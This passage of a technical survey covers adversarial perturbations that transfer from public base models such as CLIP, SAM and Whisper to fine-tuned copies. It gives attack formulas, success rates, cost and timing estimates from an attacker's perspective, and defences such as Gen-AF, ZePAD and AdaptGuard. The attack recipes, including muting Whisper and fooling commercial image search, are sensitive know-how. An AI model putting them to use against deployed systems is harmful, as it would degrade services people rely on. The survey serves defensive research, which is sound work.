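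The lower figures may include much damage that any disturbance would cause. Zhang and colleagues computed 15 perturbations with five methods on CLIP's ResNet-50, ALBEF and TCL. On CLIP's ViT-B/32, the perturbations' MSCOCO success rates all fell between 29.9% and 33.9%, whatever the source model or method. The simplest explanation is that almost any strong pattern of that size would have a success rate of about 30% against this model, but the paper has no random-noise control to confirm it.

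The effect was modest on other tasks. The perturbation from CLIP lowered ALBEF's accuracy at locating described objects from 51.2% to 48.5% on one test set. It lowered a standard score for captions by another model, BLIP, from 131.4 to 114.8.

### UnivIntruder: a chosen wrong answer from unrelated classifiers

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used CLIP to attack ordinary image classifiers. Their attack, UnivIntruder, is targeted, meaning that one perturbation should make a classifier put every picture in a chosen class, such as "hen". The success rate is the share of perturbed test pictures that the classifier puts in that class.

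The attacker needs the names of all the target's labels and a relevant set of public images, and must know roughly what the task is, including the size of the input images. The attacker does not need the target's weights, training data or base model. Most of the other attacks on fine-tuned models assume that the attacker knows the base model but not the labels.

UnivIntruder turns CLIP into a stand-in for the target by comparing changes in its features:

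1. Take a labelled public picture, say of a dog, and subtract its clean features from its perturbed ones. The result, D, is the direction in which the perturbation moved the picture.
2. Subtract the text features of "dog" from those of "hen". The result, T, is the direction in which the attacker wants to move it.
3. Do the same for each of the target's other labels, which gives the directions Nᵢ to avoid.
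4. Change the perturbation to lower the loss

L = −log [ exp(cos(D, T)) / (exp(cos(D, T)) + Σᵢ exp(cos(D, Nᵢ))) ]

Subtraction mostly removes whatever the public pictures have in common. If they all have a slight blue tint, for example, it affects the clean and perturbed features in about the same way and mostly cancels in D. The program also slightly rotates, shifts and rescales the perturbed pictures, flips them, and covers parts of them with three rectangles.

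These random changes were essential. On ImageNet classifiers of the ResNet family, the full method had a success rate of 77.6%, compared with 2.4% without the changes. The rate was 20.4% when Xu and colleagues removed only the labels to avoid, and 66.8% when they only replaced the feature differences with the features themselves.

### A large budget and a favourable target class

With a perturbation budget of ε = 32/255, about an eighth of the pixel range, the average success rate was 96.5% on CIFAR-10 classifiers, 94.5% on CIFAR-100, about 86% on Caltech-101 and 67.1% on ImageNet. Ten volunteers in a study could usually see the perturbation at this budget. Halving the budget to 16/255 lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 to 71.1%.

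The next table compares attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with results averaged over seven architecture families. FFT runs a new optimisation for each image, while CGNC uses a trained generator to produce each perturbation.

| Attack | Model used to compute it | ε = 32/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivIntruder | CLIP | 69.7% | 30.4% |
| CGNC | CLIP | 28.2% | 3.8% |
| FFT | CLIP | 11.2% | 4.0% |
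| CGNC | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 66.9% | 28.5% |
| FFT | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 65.3% | 16.5% |

Using CLIP and a list of labels, UnivIntruder produced a single fixed perturbation that did about as well as CGNC did using a model trained on the target's own data. The older methods lost most of their effect with CLIP, so the choice of source model alone does not explain the result. UnivIntruder also worked with two other image-text models as the source, reaching 51.5% and 65.0% at the larger perturbation budget.

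The target class matters as much as the source. The ImageNet results in the table are for "hen". With "labrador retriever" as the target, average success at the larger budget was 23.0%. On CIFAR-100, average success ranged from 93.6% for "bicycle" to 40.5% for "road". An attacker who needs a particular wrong answer may therefore succeed much less often than in the main results.

Some of the CIFAR targets resemble a fine-tuned model whose base the attacker doesn't know. Xu and colleagues made their ViT and Swin classifiers by fine-tuning public weights for seven epochs. The Swin classifiers can't have been fine-tuned from the CLIP encoder, because the architectures differ, yet the attack's average success rate on them was 95.4% on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on CIFAR-100. These figures are for the larger perturbation budget and very small images.

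The attack also worked on four commercial image-search services whose models are not public. With 100 pictures, perturbations of 16/255 and "hen" as the target, more than 40% of searches on each service returned the target itself. On a broader measure that also counts similar-looking objects and related animals, the rate was 53% on Google and 84% on Baidu. Four earlier attacks reached only 6% to 23% on the same services by that measure, so ordinary search errors explain little of the attack's success.

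### What secrecy about the base model would protect

Guessing the wrong encoder clearly weakened the attack in the pathology tests, but the classifiers still lost roughly 48 to 72 points of accuracy. If a perturbation computed on Prov-GigaPath would have cut its classifier's accuracy to about 12%, as the matching perturbation did for UNI2-h, then hiding the encoder's identity preserved about 36 points. That would be a real benefit, but the classifier would still be wrong about half the time, which is too often for it to be usable.

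Keeping the base model secret did more against ETU, whose success rate on MSCOCO fell from 93.6% to about a third on models with other training objectives. It did little against UnivIntruder at the larger budget, because that attack doesn't rely on the base model. UMI-GRAT was less effective whenever it was computed on the wrong size of SAM, and attacks on π0 computed on unrelated robot models ranged from nearly harmless to severe. For generative vision-language models, a 2024 study found that optimised images transferred little except between nearly identical models, while a 2025 study reported transfer from a base model to its fine-tuned copies.

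A defender could also hide the labels, but Xu and colleagues found that rewording them lowered UnivIntruder's success by no more than five points. Labels that CLIP cannot interpret gave better protection. On a face-recognition task, celebrities' names worked poorly as targets, but success rose above 90% when the attacker replaced each name with four photographs of the person.

We can only infer how long a base model would stay secret. In a field with few good public encoders, an attacker can pool all of them, and the pool probably includes the hidden one. An attacker who can send queries might also identify the base model directly, as the owners of language models do with fingerprinting questions. But nearly all the pathology evidence comes from frozen encoders. Full fine-tuning would probably weaken a perturbation from the wrong base model further, so secrecy may protect a heavily fine-tuned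 copy better than these figures suggest. Among the experiments here, only those on the small CIFAR copies tested full fine-tuning together with a wrong base model.

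## Offline cost and online speed

An attacker can do most of the computation on the base model in advance or leave it until an input arrives. The choice matters most for live video and speech, where a perturbation that is ready too late is useless. Adding a fixed pattern takes the least online work, and a full optimisation for each input takes the most.

| Online work for each input | Example | What the attacker needs when the input arrives |
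|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed pattern | L4A, AdvEncoder | The pattern |
| Run a trained generator once | *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* | The generator |
| Take a few gradient steps from a precomputed start | UMI-GRAT | The start and the base model |
| Run a full optimisation | *Downstream Transfer Attack* | The base model |

A fixed pattern for a 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, or about 150 kilobytes at one byte each. To apply it, a program adds each value to the matching pixel value and clips the result. In the telesurgery tests, this took 0.1 milliseconds per frame, far less than a trained generator needed.

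### Running a generator for each picture

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* trains a generator G that takes a picture x and returns a perturbation made for it. The attacker chooses a target picture x_t, keeps the encoder E fixed and trains G to minimise

2 ‖E(x + G(x)) − E(x_t)‖ + ‖G(x)‖

The first term moves the features of every perturbed picture towards those of the target picture, and the second keeps the change small. Training requires the encoder, but afterwards the attacker only has to run G once for each new picture.

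This extra pass lets the attacker choose the wrong answer, which one shared perturbation did much less reliably. In the paper's comparison of the two methods on seven encoders, the generator almost never failed. The main results include three more encoders, which were harder to attack, and the generator's average success rates over all ten are 95% to 99% with the same surrogate pictures.

The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of computing a new perturbation for each image. For the shared perturbation, the researchers also removed the generator and optimized the pixels directly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. AdvEncoder shows that a generator can learn to produce a single perturbation, so a targeted version of it would have been a better control.

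Cosine similarity usually worked well as the loss in untargeted attacks. In targeted attacks, it gave 100% success on some encoders and 0% on others, while the plain distance in the formula was reliable. The paper's explanation is that cosine similarity ignores the length of the feature vectors, which a targeted attack also has to match.

The generator still depends on its surrogate data. When the researchers trained it on CIFAR-10 and attacked classifiers of animal photographs, average success was only 61%, and on the MoCo v3 encoder it was 21%. Fine-tuning on STL10 also reduced success on one encoder, ReSSL, by more than the overall average suggests, from almost 100% to 84%. Success on the other five fine-tuned encoders stayed above 99%. The paper gives no value for ε, so these rates are hard to compare with those of other attacks.

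### Optimising on the base model for each input

*Downstream Transfer Attack* runs a new optimisation on the base model for every picture. A vision transformer represents a picture as a set of vectors called tokens, here 197 of them. The attack lowers the average cosine similarity between the clean and the perturbed tokens, and it chooses which layers to disturb for each picture:

1. Start with random noise within the budget and take three gradient steps against the first layer.
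2. If the similarity at that layer is now below 0.25, stop.
3. Otherwise, start again and take 20 steps against all the layers from the fourth to the last. Note the four layers where the similarity fell most.
4. Start a third time and take 20 steps against those four layers.

Each picture takes either 3 steps or 43. On copies fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, perturbations with a lower similarity on the base model had a higher success rate, whichever layer the researchers attacked. An attacker can therefore use this similarity to judge a perturbation without access to the target. Error rates on the base model were a poor guide to transferability for Ban and Dong, whose most transferable attack looked weak on ImageNet.

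The table compares the method with L4A's fixed pattern and with NRDM, an older per-input attack that the researchers always aimed at the eighth layer. It shows raw error rates averaged over ten fully fine-tuned copies of each base model.

| How the base model was trained | L4A (fixed pattern) | NRDM (per input) | Downstream Transfer Attack (per input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 94.74% | 71.41% | 94.77% |
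| AugReg | 34.39% | 93.60% | 96.44% |
| DINO | 23.02% | 82.47% | 88.13% |

On the fine-tuned MAE models, computing a perturbation online for each input gained 0.03 points over using a fixed pattern. The gain was also small on other tasks built on MAE. An object detector's score fell from 51.5 to 35.6 under the per-input attack and to 35.7 under L4A. On segmentation, the per-input attack lowered the score only about two points more than L4A did.

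On AugReg and DINO, the per-input attack was more than 60 points stronger than L4A. The difference was similar on a larger AugReg transformer, where the per-input attack averaged 75% over four datasets and L4A averaged under 5%. Ordinary mistakes on clean pictures could account for most of that 5%.

These gaps reflect the choice of layer as well as the value of online work, because L4A always attacks the first layer. NRDM also optimises for each picture, yet it did 23 points worse than the fixed pattern on MAE, so the choice of layer evidently matters a great deal. A fixed pattern computed against the right layers of AugReg or DINO might close part of the gap.

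### What N inputs cost

The total computing cost of attacking N inputs is

C(N) = C_offline + N × c_online

where C_offline is the one-time cost of the offline stage and c_online is the cost of each input. Suppose one attack has an offline cost C and an online cost c₁, and another has no offline stage but a higher online cost c₂. The totals are equal when C + N × c₁ = N × c₂, so the break-even number of inputs is

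N* = C / (c₂ − c₁)

Below N*, the attack with no offline stage takes less computation. If c₁ is at least as large as c₂, precomputation never saves computation, so it is worthwhile only if it gives a higher success rate.

### Timings on one graphics card

Xia and colleagues timed six attacks on SAM with its smallest encoder, using 512-by-512-pixel images and one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. The last column converts each time into frames at 30 frames a second, or one frame every 0.033 seconds.

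| Attack | Pictures processed per step | Time per image | Frames that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (standard, ten steps) | 1 | 0.32 s | 10 |
| UMI-GRAT (precomputed start) | 1 | 0.36 s | 11 |
| ILPD | 1 | 0.66 s | 20 |
| DMI-FGSM | 2 | 0.69 s | 21 |
| BSR | 8 | 2.91 s | 87 |
| PGN | 8 | 3.96 s | 119 |

The slower attacks mostly do more computation at each step. DMI-FGSM, BSR and PGN compute gradients on several altered versions of the image, while ILPD first runs a separate attack to find a direction for its main attack.

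Slower attacks were not reliably stronger. On the CT copy, PGN took almost four seconds and did slightly less damage than the standard attack, which took a third of a second. UMI-GRAT, by far the strongest attack there, took an eighth as long as BSR, the best of the earlier attacks.

The online stage that Xia and colleagues call "real-time" is too slow for ordinary video. Eleven cards taking turns could process every frame of a 30-frame-per-second stream, but each frame would still come out 0.36 seconds late. Ten steps take 0.32 seconds, or about 0.03 seconds each, so one card has time for roughly one step per frame. The published tests all use ten steps, so they don't show how well a single step from the precomputed start would work.

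### How long a fixed pattern takes to pay for itself

The same timings allow a rough estimate of the offline cost. The offline stage makes seven passes over 20,000 photographs, which is 140,000 visits to a photograph. Each visit includes five gradient steps for one of the method's two goals and an unstated number for the other, so this estimate assumes ten in total. At 0.32 seconds for ten steps, the offline stage would take

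140,000 × 0.32 s = 44,800 s, or about 12 GPU-hours.

If a fixed pattern took this much computation to produce and almost none to apply, its total computation would match that of the standard ten-step attack after 44,800 / 0.32 = 140,000 images. This equals the number of visits because each visit is assumed to take as much computation as one attack.

The offline stage probably took more GPU time than this estimate, because the timings are for SAM's smallest encoder and Xia and colleagues used the largest. If each step took five times as long on the larger encoder, the offline stage would need about 62 GPU-hours, and the break-even point would rise to 700,000 images.

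UMI-GRAT can never make up for its offline computation through online speed, because its online stage is slower than the standard attack. Its precomputed start is worthwhile only if it raises the success rate enough, and it raised the rate mainly on camouflage images.

The main advantages of a fixed pattern are that it adds almost no delay and that the device applying it needs neither the base model nor a graphics card. One card running the ten-step attack could not keep up with a camera running at 30 frames a second, which produces 140,000 frames in 78 minutes. Saving computation would not be a reason for an attacker with a few thousand pictures to choose a fixed pattern.

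Some fixed patterns also take much less computation. Ban and Dong's first-layer attack ran for up to 60,000 iterations with 16 images each, or 960,000 passes. On their vision transformer, each pass goes through only the first of twelve blocks, so the total equals roughly 80,000 full passes through the encoder. UMI-GRAT's offline stage takes an estimated 1.4 million full passes through a larger encoder.

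### A control loop with a deadline

Some systems make decisions too quickly for a slow attack to work. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) studied mobile networks in which apps from different companies help to control the base stations. One kind of controller makes a decision every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Gajjar and colleagues consider per-input attacks too slow for this controller, so they use a universal perturbation. They allow per-input attacks on a second kind, which takes more than a second, and up to several hours, to make a decision.

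The main target is an app that detects jamming from images of the radio signal. The attacker has no base model, so it trains clones by watching the app's inputs and outputs. With one of the clones and a limit of 0.2 on the change to any input value, a one-step per-input attack lowered the app's accuracy to 66.2%, while the universal perturbation left it at 89.2%. At a limit of 0.5, accuracy was 22.1% under the per-input attack and 37.3% under the universal perturbation.

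The universal perturbation used much less of its budget than the per-input attack, which explains some of this gap. At the 0.2 limit, it changed each value by 0.064 on average, while the per-input attack changed each value by 0.194. When the limit was raised to 0.5, the universal perturbation's average change was still only 0.159, yet it did far more damage than the per-input attack did at 0.2. On this clone, the universal perturbation therefore did more damage for a given average change.

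### Slowing down an object tracker

An object detector finds the objects in each video frame, and a tracker matches them with objects from earlier frames. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a perturbation meant to slow this process by making the detector report objects that are not there. Many recent detectors do the same amount of computing for every frame, but the tracker compares each detection with each object it is already following, so false detections give it more work.

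The detector has a fixed number of slots, each of which can report one object with a confidence cᵢ. It reports the object if cᵢ exceeds a threshold τ, here 0.25. A simple count of reported objects has no useful gradient, so the attack maximises the sum of

wᵢ = σ(50 (cᵢ − τ))

where σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. A confidence of 0.05 gives a wᵢ of almost 0, 0.24 gives 0.38, 0.26 gives 0.62 and 0.90 gives 1. A second term spreads the false objects over the picture, so that the tracker follows each one separately. For RT-DETR, one of the three detectors tested, the attack raises the confidence of every slot towards a fixed level above the threshold.

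Gu and colleagues describe a per-frame version and a universal version. The per-frame version takes 40 or 60 gradient steps, so each step would have to finish in less than a millisecond to keep up with 30 frames a second. For the universal version, they average the gradients over training frames offline and then add the same pattern to every new frame. They describe the per-frame version as stronger but report timing results only for the universal one, so the size of the difference is unknown.

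The table shows the effect on 593 frames of driving video, with ε = 8/255 and the widely used tracker ByteTrack. Gu and colleagues measured all times on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots.

| Detector | Detections per frame, clean → attacked | Increase in tracker time | Increase in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 6.0 → 9.1 | 1.25× | 1.11× |
| YOLOv10 | 5.9 → 14.2 | 1.59× | 1.24× |
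| RT-DETR | 22.8 → 65.4 | 2.22× | 1.22× |

With ByteTrack, the system still met every 33-millisecond deadline at this budget. Severe delays appeared only at 32/255, where volunteers in the UnivIntruder study could usually see the perturbation. At 32/255, YOLOv10 with ByteTrack took 6.9 times as long and missed 62% of its deadlines. With OC-SORT, which spends more of its time on matching, the system missed every deadline.

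The offline stage can also give uneven results. Another RT-DETR pattern, computed separately at the same budget and tested on the same frames, raised detections to only 36.8 per frame instead of 65.4. An attacker might therefore compute several patterns and keep the best, which would multiply the offline computation but leave the online computation unchanged.

In TrackFlood, the attacker has the deployed detector's weights and computes a separate pattern for each detector. The paper does not test transfer from a base model to a fine-tuned copy.

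### A sound that has to come before the speech

Whisper, a public speech-recognition model from OpenAI, writes a transcript piece by piece and stops when it produces a special end marker. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a 0.64-second sound that, placed before any speech, makes Whisper produce this marker first, so the transcript is empty.

This attack requires a universal sound when the speech is live, because the sound has to finish before the speaker begins, and no computer, however fast, can tailor it to speech that hasn't happened yet. For an existing recording, an attacker could compute a separate sound.

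Write s for the sound, xⱼ for the training recordings and s ⊕ xⱼ for the sound followed by the recording. Raina and colleagues

maximise Πⱼ P(end marker first | s ⊕ xⱼ) subject to |s| ≤ 0.02

where the limit applies to every sample of the sound and keeps it quieter than normal speech. At 16,000 samples a second, the sound has only 10,240 values. They used about five hours of audiobook recordings and computed a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models. On new audiobook recordings, the sounds silenced between 97.8% and 99.7%, while a random sound had no effect. The failures were mostly longer recordings, and even there the transcripts became much shorter.

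The offline stage took 0.45 hours for the smallest of the four model sizes tested and 8.4 hours for the largest, on an A100 data-centre graphics card. For two of the eight models, Raina and colleagues had to try two or three random starting points to find a strong enough sound.

The sounds worked almost as well on talks, television and volunteers' recordings, where they silenced 92% to 100% of samples. They were less reliable when Whisper translated speech into English instead of transcribing it, with success ranging from 8% to almost 100% depending on the model and language.

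Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, used the same approach to make Whisper translate speech that it should have transcribed. With French speech, a quiet 0.64-second sound produced output that was on average 43% likely to be English, according to a language detector. Allowing ten times the amplitude raised this to 62%. A 5.12-second sound with an amplitude limit of 2.0 raised it to 98%, but digital audio normally runs from −1 to 1, so in practice this sound had no loudness limit. The attack usually worked either completely or not at all on a given recording.

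Neither study tests a fine-tuned copy of Whisper. Raina and colleagues tested transfer between model sizes, and the success rate was zero for all six pairs they list. One sound computed on three English-only models of different sizes silenced two of them on at least 98% of recordings and had no effect on the third.

Their explanation is that the end marker, unlike a word, has no natural sound, so each model has its own. They compared the marker's position among ordinary words in different models. For most pairs of English-only models, the marker's position differed far more than a typical word's. But for some multilingual pairs, such as the smallest model and the one called "small", it differed no more than a typical word's, and the sound still did not transfer.

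These results are weak evidence about fine-tuned copies, because OpenAI trained each size of Whisper separately. A fine-tuned copy starts with the base model's version of the marker and may keep it, so a sound computed on the base model could well transfer better to a copy than to another size.

### Access, alignment and distortion

Even if a pattern takes only 0.1 milliseconds to add, the attacker needs a way to get it into the model's input. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who has taken over the camera's driver, its image processor or the network link, or who can shine light into the sensor. In the mobile-network study, the attacker might control an app that has permission to change shared network data. Such access may be harder to get than the perturbation itself, and measurements in GPU-hours and milliseconds don't include that difficulty.

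The pattern also has to line up with the input. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested what happens when it shifts, turns or changes brightness before it combines with the picture, as a sticker on a camera lens might. They sampled 738 random changes of each kind and counted how often the altered pattern still changed at least 60% of an ImageNet classifier's labels. The number comes from a standard bound. To estimate a proportion to within ψ with probability 1 − φ, it is enough to take

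n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

samples, which gives 738 when ψ and φ are both 0.05.

The table compares a pattern made with the 2016 algorithm and one that Xu and Singh computed to withstand these changes.

| Change to the pattern | Standard pattern still works | Robust pattern still works |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of up to 2 pixels | 35.9% | 97.1% |
| Rotation up to 5° and scaling up to 5%, with changes in brightness and contrast | 22.3% | 96.1% |
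| Rotation up to 20° | 0.0% | 93.2% |
| Smaller rotation, shift, shear, scaling, brightness and contrast changes together | 0.0% | 86.4% |

A shift of at most two pixels pushed the standard pattern below the 60% mark in nearly two thirds of cases. A score of 0% means only that the pattern never reached that mark, and it may still have had some effect.

To make the robust pattern, Xu and Singh average the loss over many random changes at each step. Their method took four times as long as plain gradient ascent over random changes, but all the extra work is offline, so applying the finished pattern takes no longer than before. When limited to the same computing time as gradient ascent, the method still did better on the hardest combination, at 72.0% compared with 63.1%.

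Robustness to one kind of distortion does not guarantee robustness to another. A pattern computed to withstand fog passed the test after only 3.9% of JPEG compressions, and one computed for shifts and rotations passed after 37.3%. A pattern computed on a broad mixture of distortions passed after 73.3%, although that mixture did not include JPEG compression. These tests distort only the pattern, so they don't directly show what happens when a video service compresses a picture that already contains the pattern.

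Xu and Singh had no equipment for printing transparent stickers, so they did not test a real camera. They did send a pattern by radio to a base station that uses a neural network to predict the quality of its connection to a phone. The robust pattern lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of the prediction by a median of 4.06 decibels. The standard pattern lowered it by 1.91, hardly more than the 1.84 from random noise.

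## Defences for whoever fine-tunes or deploys the model

The publisher of a base model can make it more robust before release, the fine-tuner can change the training procedure, and the operator can filter inputs to the fine-tuned model. In the published tests, fine-tuning on perturbed images helped most. In most of these tests, the attacker computed the perturbation on the public base model and did not adapt it to the defence, so the results probably overstate the protection.

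### Hardening the base model

Adversarial training looks for weights that work well even under the worst perturbation within a budget:

minimise over the weights E [ max loss(x + δ) ], where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Adversarial perturbations can also be used to train an encoder without labels. The hardened variant of SimCLR uses them to make some of the altered pictures that the encoder learns to match.

Ban and Dong trained a ResNet-50 this way and computed new perturbations on it, so their attacker had access to the hardened encoder. They then compared ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning. The table gives raw error rates under the strongest version of L4A, averaged over ten tasks.

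| Base model | Fine-tuning | Error rate under L4A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 77.80% |
| Hardened | Ordinary | 68.91% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 30.80% |
| Hardened | Adversarial | 31.60% |

Hardening the base model lowered the error rate by only nine points when the user then fine-tuned it normally. Adversarial fine-tuning lowered it by 47 points, and starting from the hardened base did not lower it further. A publisher can therefore do little for users who fine-tune without precautions.

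The AdvEncoder study had similar results. Zhou and colleagues hardened a SimCLR encoder on ImageNet and attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier built on it. Their results, reported only in a chart, show that the faint perturbation became slightly less effective but succeeded again at a larger budget, while the patch remained as effective as before. The patch result is unsurprising, because this kind of training usually covers small changes to every pixel, and a patch makes large changes to a few.

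### How much error remains after adversarial fine-tuning

On the texture dataset DTD, Ban and Dong's adversarially fine-tuned copy had an error rate of about 51% under the L4A attack. It would probably make many of those errors on clean images too, since the copy fine-tuned without a defence gets 29% of clean textures wrong and adversarial training usually raises the error rate on clean images.

The supplement gives no clean error rates for the adversarially fine-tuned copies, but the weakest attack gives a rough upper limit. On textures, the error rate under that attack was 37.23%. If the attack did not lower the error rate, the clean rate is at most about 37%, and L4A adds at least 13 points. Across all ten tasks, the same reasoning gives a clean error rate of at most 22% and an increase from L4A of at least nine points. On the undefended copies, L4A added 64 points.

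The attacker in this test computed the perturbation on the ordinary base model and did not adapt it to adversarial fine-tuning.

### Gen-AF: small changes to the encoder

Adversarial fine-tuning can destroy the features that made the base model useful. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, proposed a method called Gen-AF to limit this damage:

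1. Compute a separate perturbation for each training picture.
2. Train the encoder and the new output layers on the perturbed pictures, with a learning rate 50 times smaller for the encoder.
3. Measure how much each layer contributes to robustness, by changing its weights slightly and recording how much the loss on perturbed pictures rises.
4. Select the 20% of layers that contribute least, freeze the others and train the selected layers on clean pictures.

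Step 2 also includes a term that preserves the arrangement of pictures in feature space. Let Wᵢⱼ be the distance between the features of clean pictures i and j, as a share of picture i's distances to all the others, and let W′ᵢⱼ be the same share for the perturbed pictures. The term is

Σᵢⱼ [ Wᵢⱼ log(Wᵢⱼ / W′ᵢⱼ) + (1 − Wᵢⱼ) log((1 − Wᵢⱼ) / (1 − W′ᵢⱼ)) ]

It is zero when the perturbations leave all the relative distances unchanged, and grows as they rearrange the pictures.

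The small encoder learning rate is essential for clean accuracy. With a SimCLR encoder and STL10 as the task, clean accuracy after the first stage was 77.84% at a learning rate of 0.0001, 56.09% at 0.001 and 24.51% at 0.01.

The main tests used ten kinds of ResNet-18 encoder and a budget of 10/255. The table averages the printed results for the encoders trained on CIFAR-10.

| Task | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, Gen-AF | Gen-AF under AdvEncoder | Gen-AF under L4A |
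|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 85.5% | 74.0% | 77.1% |
| STL10 | 82.4% | 78.8% | 67.4% | 59.7% |
| Animal photographs | 80.0% | 91.4% | 85.6% | 73.2% |
| Traffic signs | 94.9% | 99.9% | 94.2% | 99.2% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 57.3% | 81.4% | 72.9% | 58.4% |

The table leaves out house numbers because the paper's ordinary accuracies for that task are almost the same as those for CIFAR-10, which suggests a mistake.

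Gen-AF lowers clean accuracy on two tasks and raises it on three, but the gains may not come from the defence. The "ordinary" baseline accuracies on CIFAR-10 and STL10 almost exactly match those in the AdvEncoder study, where the encoder was frozen, so the baseline encoder was probably frozen too. Gen-AF trains the encoder, and full fine-tuning without the defence might have raised accuracy just as much.

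Gen-AF also failed on some encoders, which the averages don't show. On the 20 ImageNet classes, the NNCLR encoder with Gen-AF classified 84.4% of clean pictures correctly but only 14.2% of those perturbed with L4A. On STL10, Gen-AF cut the clean accuracy of the BYOL encoder from 83.2% to 60.6%. Fine-tuners therefore have to test Gen-AF on the particular encoder they use.

Zhou and colleagues also compared Gen-AF with older forms of adversarial training, using a SimCLR encoder pre-trained on ImageNet, with STL10 as the downstream task. The best of the older methods, TRADES, reached 50.8% accuracy on clean pictures and 50.7% under AdvEncoder, while Gen-AF reached 68.7% and 62.3%. The paper does not say whether the older methods also used a small learning rate for the encoder. If they didn't, they might have done badly for the same reason as the weaker settings of Gen-AF.

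These tests used attacks computed on public encoders. An attacker who knew of the defence could run Gen-AF on the same base model with other labelled pictures and compute the perturbation on the resulting model. It is hard to predict how much this would help, because perturbations computed on another fine-tuned copy worked better than those from the base model in the robot tests but worse on handwritten digits.

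### ZePAD: three encoders and a vote

In 2026, Lei and colleagues proposed ZePAD, which combines three encoders. Two are public encoders with different training methods, which the fine-tuner trains further on perturbed pictures. The third is one that the fine-tuner trains from the start on clean local data. Each encoder has its own classifier. If m is the highest probability that a classifier gives to any class, its vote has a weight proportional to

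c = m · exp(3(m − 0.5))

A classifier with m = 0.9 gets a weight c of about 2.99 and one with m = 0.5 gets 0.5, so the more confident classifier counts six times as much. In practice this weighting matters little. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AdvEncoder was 77.7% with it and 75.8% with a plain average.

The next table gives averages over 11 encoders trained on CIFAR-10, with the attack at 10/255. In the last column, the fine-tuner did the adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and then reused the encoders for the new task.

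| Task | Clean, no defence | Clean, ZePAD | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, ZePAD | Attacked, ZePAD tuned on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 82.6% | 82.5% | 52.0% | 73.1% | 73.2% |
| Animal photographs | 88.5% | 98.1% | 54.2% | 88.5% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 79.2% | 94.5% | 17.2% | 74.9% | 55.0% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 63.1% | 73.4% | 33.2% | 62.5% | 51.3% |
| House numbers | 66.4% | 94.6% | 13.1% | 87.0% | 59.5% |

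Lei and colleagues say their defence, ZePAD, does not reduce clean accuracy. Their baseline again appears to be a frozen encoder, and it is weak on traffic signs. Ordinary training reached 94.9% on that task in the Gen-AF study, slightly more than ZePAD. ZePAD also runs three encoders on every image.

Lei and colleagues compared ZePAD with Gen-AF only on STL10, where ZePAD did better on both clean and attacked images. Results reported separately for the two defences suggest that Gen-AF is stronger on traffic signs and the ImageNet classes, although the experimental set-ups differ. The ZePAD paper also states that Gen-AF lowers clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%, but those figures seem to come from two different encoders. On the encoder where Gen-AF reached 68.69%, ordinary training reached only 62.81%, so Gen-AF seems to have raised clean accuracy there.

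ZePAD works partly because the attacker doesn't know all three encoders. In one test on animal photographs, accuracy under attack was 35.5% with the original encoder, 59.4% with three encoders and no adversarial training, and 74.7% with the full defence. Lei and colleagues then let the attacker use both public encoders, which they call a "white-box" setting. ZePAD's accuracy under attack stayed about as high on most tasks but fell from 62.5% to 52.4% on the ImageNet classes. This attacker still lacked the adversarially tuned weights and the private third encoder, so a true white-box attack could do far more damage.

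The protection also weakens as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack averaged 79.5% over five encoders at 10/255 and 57.8% at 16/255.

### AdaptGuard: copying the behaviour without the weights

In *AdaptGuard*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) studied a user who adapts a classifier from an untrusted provider to a new kind of picture, for example drawings instead of product photographs. The new pictures belong to the same classes but have no labels. The provider can compute a universal perturbation on the original classifier and use it against the adapted one.

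AdaptGuard starts from a different network with public ImageNet weights and trains it to imitate the outputs of the provider's model on the user's pictures (distillation). It also trains the new network to give the same outputs when the pictures are perturbed. The perturbations grow from zero to 4/255 during training, because strong ones would disrupt a network that has not yet learned the task. The user then runs the normal adaptation method on the new network.

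The table shows accuracy without and with AdaptGuard on three image datasets, using SHOT as the adaptation method. The perturbation budget is 10/255 for the two universal attacks and 4/255 for the per-input attack.

| Collection | Clean | Classic universal perturbation | Universal perturbation from GAP | Per-input attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 88.8% → 85.8% | 69.2% → 85.1% | 57.6% → 76.1% | 11.1% → 84.7% |
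| OfficeHome | 71.9% → 68.6% | 44.9% → 67.8% | 40.5% → 65.6% | 13.7% → 67.1% |
| DomainNet126 | 66.8% → 64.0% | 57.4% → 63.3% | 46.3% → 60.5% | 26.1% → 60.5% |

AdaptGuard removes most of the damage but lowers clean accuracy by about three points. On Office, Sheng and colleagues tested a simpler defence, which adds an adversarial training term to SHOT. Its clean accuracy was 88.2%. It did nearly as well as AdaptGuard against the two universal attacks, with accuracies of 84.7% and 75.8%, but not against the per-input attack, where accuracy fell to 63.9%. On DomainNet126, AdaptGuard was clearly better, because the simpler defence lowered clean accuracy to 60.5%.

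Discarding the provider's weights through distillation did not help by itself. In an ablation on three adaptation tasks, accuracy under the classic perturbation averaged 62.8% with no defence and 61.1% with distillation alone. Adding perturbed pictures raised it to 74.8%, and gradually increasing their strength raised it to 79.0%. One possible reason distillation alone did not help is that the new network starts from the same ImageNet weights as the one it replaces, if the provider also used them, as is common. The new network may also learn some of the weakness from the outputs of the provider's model.

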